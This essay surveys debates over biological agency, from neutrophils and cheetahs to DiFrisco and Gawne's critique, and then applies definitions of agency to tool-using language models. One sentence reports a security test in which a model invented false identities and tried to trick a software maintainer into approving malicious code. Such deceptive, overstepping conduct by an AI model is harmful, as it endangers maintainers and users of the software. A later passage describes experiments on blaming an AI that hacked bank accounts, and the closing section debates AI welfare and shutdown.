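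Okasha also distinguishes four concepts of an agent, ranging from minimal to intentional. The minimal agent, as Moss (2024) explains it in *Concepts of Agency*, is any source of action whose motive force is internal. The intelligent agent of AI research senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to them. The rational agent of economics chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences. The intentional agent acts on a prior mental intention.

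The neutrophil is an agent in the minimal sense, because it crawls under its own power, and in the AI researchers' sense, because it changes direction when the trail does. A single chase cannot show that it has consistent preferences, since that would take a series of choices. Nothing in the film suggests that it has intentions.

The film supports Okasha's "as if" motive better than the claim that organisms are distinctive, because a neutrophil is only part of an organism. It cannot divide, and it usually dies within days. A thermostat also counts as an agent in the AI researchers' sense. Okasha suggests that none of the four concepts captures what is special about organisms, because none includes autonomy.

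### What goals might explain

To illustrate the case for agency, Ball imagines dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's path, but even a rough prediction of the pigeon's behaviour must take into account that it does not want to hit the ground. The philosopher Denis Walsh drew a general distinction from such cases in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). An *object theory* explains a thing's behaviour by laws external to it, while an *agent theory* explains it by the thing's pursuit of its own purposes.

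Besides goals, Walsh's agents have a *repertoire*, the range of things they can do. They also encounter *affordances*, features of their situation that help or hinder them in pursuing those goals. A narrow gap between two red blood cells is an opportunity for a neutrophil, which can squeeze through it, but an obstacle to a cell too stiff to change shape. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's book, suggests that many practising biologists would agree with this picture of organisms.

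In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two tests for an account that tries to make agency scientifically respectable. The first, *causal location*, is whether the account can describe the physical conditions that make something an agent without using the idea of agency. The second, *explanatory indispensability*, is whether goals explain anything that causes and mechanisms alone do not.

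Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. When the cheetah turns left to follow it, a physiologist can trace the movement to nerves and muscles. Its goal of catching the gazelle explains why it turned left and not right, because the cheetah, like Rosenblueth and Wiener's car, would have gone right if its target had. The goal also makes turning left the appropriate response and turning right a mistake.

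Fulda then compares two kinds of account. A *constitutive* account, such as Moreno and Mossio's, defines agency by the organisation that keeps a living thing alive, and treats maintaining that organisation as the living thing's goal. This passes the test of causal location, because one can describe membranes and enzymes without mentioning agents. But Fulda thinks it gets goals wrong, since an animal can fail to catch an insect without ceasing to exist. The neutrophil is a further difficulty because, as Fulda notes, it engulfs bacteria to protect its host, not to feed itself.

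Walsh gives a *dynamical* account of agency, which defines it by how an organism behaves in its surroundings across many possible circumstances. Fulda thinks this account captures what goals explain. However, it leaves out the organism's internal workings and defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another, so it does not specify what a physical thing must be like to be an agent.

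Fulda proposes combining the dynamical and constitutive accounts of agency, and compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but all resist flowing, and physicists can describe the flow without tracking each molecule. Similarly, a cheetah and an amoeba both pursue prey, though only the cheetah has a brain. The dynamical account describes the pattern they share, and the constitutive account describes how living matter produces it.

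The comparison is good evidence that goals are useful in explaining behaviour, but weaker evidence that they are indispensable. A sufficiently detailed model of a neutrophil's receptors and filaments would also predict that the cell turns right when the trail does. Fulda says that if the pathway by which a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire. Yet E. coli that lack CheY, the protein that triggers tumbling, keep swimming and do not climb the gradient. His better example is *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that responds to repeated irritation by switching between several kinds of avoidance in a non-random order. An observer who knows that it is trying to avoid harm can make sense of all of them without knowing the mechanism behind each.

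### The case against agency

*Biological agency*, a 2025 paper by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, argues that the concept of agency explains nothing in biology outside the study of humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex brains. It holds that two established methods together already explain goal-directed behaviour. Studies of mechanism explain how a neutrophil turns towards a bacterium. Natural selection explains why it has that mechanism, since animals whose white blood cells caught bacteria left more offspring.

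Their main complaint, like Scheffler's point about the cat at the mousehole, is that behaviour alone does not settle which goals an organism has. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite disturbances, but calling death their goal is not biologically meaningful. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, an observer who reads goals off outcomes might conclude that it was trying to die.

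Human intuitions about what is good for an organism do not help either. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that we can find out whether the frenzy is adaptive only by seeing whether males that take part have more offspring.

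They also doubt that goals explain bodily processes. Someone who says that a wound closes because the body has the goal of healing cannot predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms. Feedback between signalling molecules, cells and tissues can explain both the healing and the failures.

Some defenders of agency reply that the organism as a whole controls its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne ask how anyone could test this. An experimenter can change a cell's temperature or remove one of its proteins, but cannot change the whole cell without changing its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that large-scale properties can affect small ones. In a nerve cell, for example, the voltage across the membrane opens and closes individual channels. But biologists discovered this by ordinary experiments, and they don't call the voltage an agent.

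Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, takes this rivalry with natural selection seriously. He describes selection as a long process of "pre-decision", which gives an organism responses to situations its ancestors regularly met. If those responses cover everything it does, the organism has nothing left to decide. Desmond therefore looks for agency in cases where inherited responses leave several courses open and the organism weighs one goal against another. A neutrophil halfway between two equally strong trails will have to go one way or the other, but so will a pencil balanced on its point, so breaking a tie is not enough for agency unless the neutrophil has weighed the options.

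### A phage, a fox and a hare

DiFrisco and Gawne illustrate their critique with a version of Heider and Simmel's animation that is instead about a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball takes the example to imply that people project purposes onto things that have none. He answers that Heider and Simmel designed the movements to tell a story, so viewers who sensed a purpose behind them were right, and could only have been wrong about where it lay.

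This is a fair point about the triangles, but Ball goes further. He holds that a phage pursuing a bacterium has a goal just as a fox pursuing a hare does, though the phage relies on simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But a phage cannot propel itself, and it drifts until it bumps into a bacterium. Ball himself had written in his 2023 survey that viruses lack the autonomy of true agents. The mistake supports the case of DiFrisco and Gawne, because it shows how easily someone can describe a pursuit without checking the mechanism. The neutrophil would have been a better example, since it does sense its target and steer towards it.

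Ball's main reply is that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. They treat agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism and selection, while he uses the word for something those explanations are about. Chemists can describe photosynthesis as the absorption of light followed by electron transfer without anyone concluding that the concept is useless. Melting is still a real process even though it consists of water molecules breaking free of their bonds. Ball agrees that agency arises from mechanisms, and concedes that some of its advocates have claimed too much for it.

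That answers the charge that agency is something beyond mechanism, at least for accounts of agency like Ball's. He also shows that natural selection explains less than it may seem to. Saying that hunger is adaptive does not explain how hunger arises or predict what a hungry fox will do. On seeing a hare, the fox may chase it, stay with its young or decide that the hare is not worth the effort, and a biologist could call any of these adaptive afterwards. But DiFrisco and Gawne also rely on the study of mechanisms to explain such details, and those mechanisms can include the fox's hunger and its experience of earlier chases.

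The comparison with photosynthesis also assumes an agreed way to measure agency, which biologists do not yet have. Researchers can measure how much carbon dioxide a leaf takes in and how much heat ice absorbs as it melts. Computer scientists have proposed scores for agency, but these depend on which goals they consider.

DiFrisco and Gawne ask for evidence of a goal other than the outcome itself, which Ball calls a good point. Experiments on neutrophils can supply some. If an experimenter releases bacterial fragments from a fine glass pipette, a neutrophil will crawl towards the tip and turn when the pipette moves. The experimenter can therefore find out what the cell is following before it arrives anywhere. However, the cell follows the pipette even with nothing there to engulf, much as E. coli will swim towards a chemical it cannot digest. The experiment does not settle whether the neutrophil's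 goal is to reach bacteria or only the fragments. DiFrisco and Gawne could say that the crawling is for catching bacteria, because that is why selection favoured it, but this answer relies on the cell's evolutionary history and not on any agency of its own.

### Fields outside and inside

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea agree that goal-directedness needs an explanation, but they look for it outside the organism. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they argue that a thing moves towards a goal when a larger structure around it, which they call a *field*, directs it. A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung heads straight away from the pile, where other beetles might steal the ball, and keeps to its course over stones and through grass. Its brain has to detect the polarised light in the sky, but only the light carries the information about which way to go. When researchers fitted beetles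 with headshields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

Gravity likewise directs a rock that falls into a well, so Babcock and McShea count the rock as goal-directed, though only minimally. It has almost no agency, because they define agency as control by fields inside the thing itself. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a rip current and the other getting away from noisy children. Inside the second swimmer, a want, which may be a large pattern of brain activity, directs the smaller brain centres that move the swimmer's muscles.

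They use "control" to mean that changes in one thing reliably show up as changes in another. An organism generally has more agency if it has more levels of control and more separate systems at each level. A beetle therefore has more agency than a bacterium, and a person has more than a beetle. A hurricane also has a little agency, because its rotation directs the eye and the eye wall within it.

In Rogers's film, the field is the cloud of protein fragments around the bacterium. Babcock and McShea's theory implies that the neutrophil would have more agency if it lost the trail and wandered at random. They say the same of a bacterium outside a food gradient, which fully controls where it goes and eventually starves. They embrace this result, arguing that organisms thrive by surrendering some of their agency to the environment. But agency in this sense differs from acting towards goals, since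 the cell has the most agency when it is making no progress towards its goal. A critic could also ask why the food gradient reduces the bacterium's agency when the noise seems to leave the swimmer's intact, since in both cases something outside gives the direction and something inside responds.

One of DiFrisco and Gawne's puzzles is whether every object with mass has the goal of being near the ground. Babcock and McShea can reply that gravity does direct such objects, but that this gives them hardly any agency. Their theory is less successful at showing that the concept of agency is useful in research. They acknowledge that it does not predict whether a thing will become goal-directed when it enters a field, because that depends on the thing's internal mechanisms. A biologist who knew that dung beetles steer by the sky could have predicted the effect of the headshields without the theory.

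### Opinion in 2026

*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, May 2026) takes a position between the two sides. It proposes that something is a candidate for having goals if it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms, many single cells and a whole honeybee colony could do this. A heart could not, because a surgeon would have to connect it to the right blood vessels. A neutrophil seems to pass only half the test, since it could survive for a while elsewhere in the body but could not reproduce.

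Bourrat and Barron also defend talk of goals as a shorthand, even for things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" can stand in for a book-length account of fluid flow, muscle and nerves. Such talk can suggest hypotheses, but it can also mislead, as when people believed that worker bees exist to serve their queen, when in fact the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron think that mechanisms could in principle explain everything that goals explain, so they would not accept that goals are indispensable in Fulda's sense.

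Ball interviewed people on several sides of the dispute for *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026). DiFrisco still held that agency is a psychological concept, and that talk of an organism's decisions is only shorthand for a mechanism. Okasha suspected that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about. The biologist Sonia Sultan, who has worked with Walsh, replied that there was nothing "spooky" about her account. She thinks agency results from natural processes, and she treats its presence throughout life as a testable hypothesis.

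Ball remains cautiously optimistic, but he concedes that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could support a research programme, so DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint on this point still stands. Such a theory would have to explain how organisms set their goals, whether anything in their cells or brains represents those goals, and how they combine information about themselves and their surroundings when they act. Henry Potter, who works on these questions with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thinks the best way forward is to develop ways to measure different dimensions of agency. A good measure would at least have to distinguish the neutrophil from the drifting bacterium it chases, which viewers of the film often fail to do.

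## A language model with tools: what the definitions say of current AI

A language model asked why a program keeps crashing will write some advice. If the model can also open the program's files, change them and run the program again, it may find and repair the fault. Saying that the system did something about the crash seems natural only in the second case.

### One model, two systems

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use the example "Elephants don't play". An untrained model might rate "purple" as the most likely next word. Training compares the model's ratings with the actual next word, "chess", and adjusts each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. To write a sentence,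 the system repeatedly chooses a next word, adds it to the text and runs the model on the result.

A conversation does not change the model's weights. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

An ordinary program can give the model such notes, and tools as well, by running it in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a text containing the task, a list of tools and any notes from earlier work.
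2. The model continues the text, perhaps with a plan or a request to use a tool.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

Errors can build up in such a loop. If each step goes right 98 per cent of the time and every step matters, a task of 50 steps succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. The system can improve on this by checking its work, for example by running a program's tests after each change.

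*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says that language models with tools have moved from suggesting code to writing, merging and deploying it on their own. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several false identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code.

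*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and contrasts it with passive AI systems. The loop clearly gives a language model some capacity of this kind. It also supplies most of what Franklin and Graesser found missing from the payroll program, since a model in the loop keeps running and its actions affect what it reads next. Other definitions require more, or something different.

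### Learning from the results of one's own actions

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that an agent must have learned some of its responses through a process sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned differently, through supervised learning. During training it labelled a picture, received the correct label and adjusted its weights. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to choose an answer for its effect on later ones.

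In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and is never told the correct action. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, it estimates the total reward that will follow, *Q*(*s*, *a*). After acting, it corrects the estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

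*R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number that gives later rewards slightly less weight.

Suppose the system is playing a game in which it can open a left door, which scores 1 point and ends the game, or a right door, which scores nothing but leads to a room with a prize worth 10. All estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each correction covers half the error. When the system first takes the prize, its estimate for taking it rises to 5. The next time it opens the right door, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for that door rises to 2.25. Its estimate for the left door never exceeds 1, so it now prefers the right door, although opening it scores nothing.

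Butlin counts DQN, but not AlexNet, as an agent. If engineers freeze DQN after training, he still counts it as an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues generally deny that frozen policies are agents, because those policies no longer adapt.

Butlin accepts an odd consequence of his view, which is that two systems could play a game identically when only one of them is an agent. Engineers could record DQN's moves and train a second system to copy them, as AlexNet learned to copy labels. The two systems might then play identically, so knowing that only DQN is an agent would not help anyone predict what they will do next. Butlin argues that their histories give them different standards of success. DQN has the goal of scoring well over a whole game, while the copy only has the function of matching each screen to a move, much as a heart has the function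 of pumping without being an agent.

Butlin concludes that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because in training their outputs do not affect their later inputs. It is less clear whether a model is an agent once engineers also reward it for replies that people like. Butlin excludes systems that only learn which option earns the most reward, if their choices leave the situation unchanged. A model's training looks like this if a whole reply counts as one choice and the next prompt does not depend on it. If each word counts as a choice, the model's earlier words change the text it continues, and it can learn to choose words for their effect on the rest of the reply.

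Rewarding a model for completing long tasks with tools fits Butlin's definition better. The model gets no reward for running a test, but the result helps it choose the next step.

### Five dimensions instead of one line

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single condition can serve every purpose for which people use the concept of agency. He proposes five dimensions of agency, so a system can be more of an agent in some respects than in others.

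| Dimension | What it involves | What a loop can add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | Working on a task despite setbacks |
| Autonomy | Acting without someone starting it each time; learning | Continuing from step to step, or starting on a schedule |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Tools |
| Planning | Choosing steps for what they make possible later | Written plans and lasting notes |
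| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and being able to reflect on them | Text that reviews earlier steps, which may or may not be reflection |

Dung himself considers models without such additions, and says they lack autonomy, because they wait for a prompt, and efficacy, because they only produce text. But he follows Dennett in ascribing a goal to a system wherever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and he thinks the goal of predicting text accurately best explains what a sufficiently complex language model does. He denies all agency only to systems that lack even this minimal goal-directedness, so a bare language model seems to be a very limited kind of agent.

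Efficacy is the most debatable dimension. A general may only give orders in a battle, yet few people would call him less of an agent than his soldiers. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has diminished agency, though they may score highly on every other dimension. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats influence as heavily dependent on deployment, so a model that only its developers can use has less influence than one that answers millions of people.

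Dung also disagrees with Butlin about what it takes to act for reasons. Butlin has argued that some reinforcement learning systems do so, because they represent what each action would lead to and how good the result would be, and choose accordingly. Dung replies that these systems are only pursuing goals in a more sophisticated way, since a person's brain also makes such calculations to guide a hand without the person knowing about them. He suggests that reasons may be a system's own only if it can represent them as reasons, reflect on them and reject them.

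The choice of dimensions depends partly on their purpose. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to control systems that might cause harm, so they measure how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. They treat these properties as separate from intelligence.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran co-wrote the definition of agency that a swimming bacterium is meant to satisfy. He and Almendros apply its three conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents.

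A language model does not keep itself in existence, and it is unclear what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it calculates. The model also has no norms of its own. Engineers choose the measure of error that guides its training, and nothing in the model breaks down if it answers badly.

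Barandiaran and Almendros are more hesitant about whether a model is the source of its interactions. A prompt starts it, and it then runs like a ball rolling downhill. But when it runs in a loop, its own output changes what it will respond to next, which they compare to the ball rewriting the landscape as it rolls. They accept that this brings the model closer to meeting the condition, but they do not accept that it makes the model an agent. They prefer to call it an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". Its text often has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from.

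As part of their evidence about norms, Barandiaran and Almendros note that models can often find mistakes in their answers when asked, but do not notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker than it was, because developers now often build planning and self-review into models, as they point out. Still, finding mistakes does not show that a system's standard is its own, since a spelling checker finds them too. Their case about norms therefore depends on whether the system has anything to lose.

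These definitions do not require an agent to have a living body. A network of habits can also sustain itself, as when someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher keeps writing philosophy and so remains one. A model in a loop might do something similar if it wrote notes about how to work, followed them and revised them. Unlike habits, the notes would not fade without use. But a programmer could make the loop delete any note the model had not used for a week, and it is hard to believe that this would turn a tool into an agent.

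A language model qualifies as an agent much more easily under other definitions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two do not match. Dai (2024) shows in *Beyond Personhood* how a language model could meet all three conditions. Its weights and current activity carry information about the world, the prompt and later training specify what it should bring about, and it acts by producing text. The philosopher Luciano Floridi also describes such models as agents, though without intelligence.

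Barandiaran and Almendros think Floridi's view is too liberal, because not every output of a system is an action. van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also questions whether these models are agents, and proposes reserving "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". Dai contrasts List and Pettit's definition with a view she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, on which an agent actively decides in accordance with its own desires. On that view, a model would need desires of its own to be an agent, and a prompt telling it what to do can't replace them.

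### Whether agency is computation

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), by the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues including Denis Walsh, goes further and argues that agency is not a kind of computation. In their view, an algorithm works on a problem that someone has already defined, whereas an organism could respond to indefinitely many things and must find out what is relevant before it has a definite problem to solve. They trace this ability to the way a living thing produces and maintains itself, and deny that any algorithm could fully capture it.

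Language models pose a problem for this argument because they can handle open-ended conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros recall that many philosophers once thought this required a common sense that nobody could program. Jaeger can reply that people had already picked out what was relevant when they wrote the training text. That explains where much of the ability came from, but people also learn from others what to pay attention to.

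Dung argues that a theory should not rule out artificial agents in advance, because it would be implausible to deny agency to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly as a human does. Jaeger could accept this but deny that a computer could ever function that way, so the dispute is about whether computation can reproduce what organisms do. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) disagrees with Jaeger and defines agency by the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, which both natural and artificial systems could have.

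### A circuit that changes its own response

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for something that engineers can measure in any system, whatever it is made of. They distinguish three classes. A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory, but a fixed rule determines how it responds. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

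*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ,

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

*I*ₜ is the input at time *t*, *T*ₜ is the rule that transforms it, *R*ₜ is the response and *ε*ₜ is random noise. *G* determines how the response changes the rule for next time. Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent must belong to Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent.

They simulated one device from each class. For the second class, they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before. For the third, they used a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity according to slow averages of its own activity. They plotted each device's output against a steady wave of input, measured its sensitivity as the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and timed the lag between input and response.

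| Device | Output against input | Sensitivity | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat (Class I) | Two fixed lines | Constant | None |
| Memristor (Class II) | A loop that repeats | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor (Class III) | A loop that drifts | Rises as the input speeds up | Grows |

The measurements separate the three devices, but the thermostat is a poor example. Its simulated switch runs on a timer regardless of the input, so it regulates nothing. Kagan and colleagues also put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which work in much the same way, in Class II. A single adaptive circuit component passes the test, so the test excludes very little that anyone would be tempted to call an agent.

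Kagan and colleagues did not test a language model. Its class would depend on whether the rule is the weights, which stay the same throughout a conversation, or how the model responds to the next message, which changes with everything it has already written. The adaptive memristor raises the same problem, because one can treat its sensitivity as part of its memory and say that a fixed rule governs both. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because that would mean agency is not an objective feature of a system. But their test seems to need a decision about where memory ends and the rule begins.

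### Frozen weights in a changing conversation

Suppose an administrator accidentally swaps two commands on an office computer, so that "archive" deletes a file and "delete" archives it. A model running in a loop has to archive a hundred files. It archives one, finds the file gone, tries "delete" on a spare copy and uses that command for the rest. The model has changed its behaviour because its actions had different effects, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent, but its weights have stayed the same.

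As with the warehouse robot whose motors were swapped, whether the model passes their test depends on what counts as its policy. It passes if the policy is how it handles files at a given point, and fails if the policy is the rule connecting its whole history to its actions.

The model will lose another file when it starts a new conversation the next day, unless it has saved a note about the swapped commands that it can use to avoid the mistake. With such a note, the whole system adapts from one day to the next, although the model inside it does not. This is a good reason to ask about the looped system and the bare model separately.

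A single success would not be enough for Kenton's test, however. The model may have switched commands because many texts describe people doing so after an accident, whether or not switching helps. To check this, an experimenter could add a backup that saves every file whichever command the model uses. If the model had been switching to keep the files, it would no longer have that reason to switch once it knew about the backup.

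### Who answers for what the system does

Companies can be legal agents without having a single mind, so legal questions about AI can be answered without first settling questions about its mind. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Three are conventional: the individual human as a moral agent, the individual human as a legal agent, and the company as a collective, non-human legal agent. Three others, including the moral responsibility of a whole nation, are contested.

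An AI system would fall into one of the two combinations that Fourie calls controversial. To be an individual, non-human moral agent, it would have to meet a standard that he thinks no current AI is likely to meet. As an individual, non-human legal agent, it could have duties or liabilities without being a moral agent. Fourie thinks this possibility will matter more when systems pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them and lawyers cannot easily trace the results to a developer or company.

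This typology does not determine whether something acts towards goals, because a parliament could give a payroll program legal duties without changing its code.

People already assign responsibility to AI according to what it chose. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026), participants read about an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts. When a user had asked only for money, participants rated the AI's causal role at 79.5 out of 100 and the user's at 50.9. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the AI's rating fell to 62.2 and the user's rose to 82. It made no significant difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal of getting money. In a version that split the AI into a language model and an agentic part, participants judged the agentic part the greater cause.

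### Agency without feeling

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat robust agency as one possible route to moral status, alongside consciousness. Roughly, a robust agent doesn't just complete tasks but pursues goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, and it may also be able to reflect on them. If such a system has desires, others can frustrate them, and this might matter for its sake even if it feels nothing. Long, Sebo and colleagues think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future, but they do not claim that current ones do.

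Kagan and colleagues, by contrast, hold that moral status requires consciousness, so only conscious agency could confer it. On this view, adding tools and a memory to a language model would not by itself give anyone a duty towards it.

Dung's five dimensions make the disagreement clearer, because none of them is defined in terms of feeling. A system could conceivably score as high as possible on all five without being conscious. Someone who thinks that desires matter in themselves might say that switching off such a system halfway through a project would wrong it. They could point out that people feel bound by a promise to a dying friend, who will never know whether they keep it. An opponent can answer that the friend was conscious when she asked for the promise.
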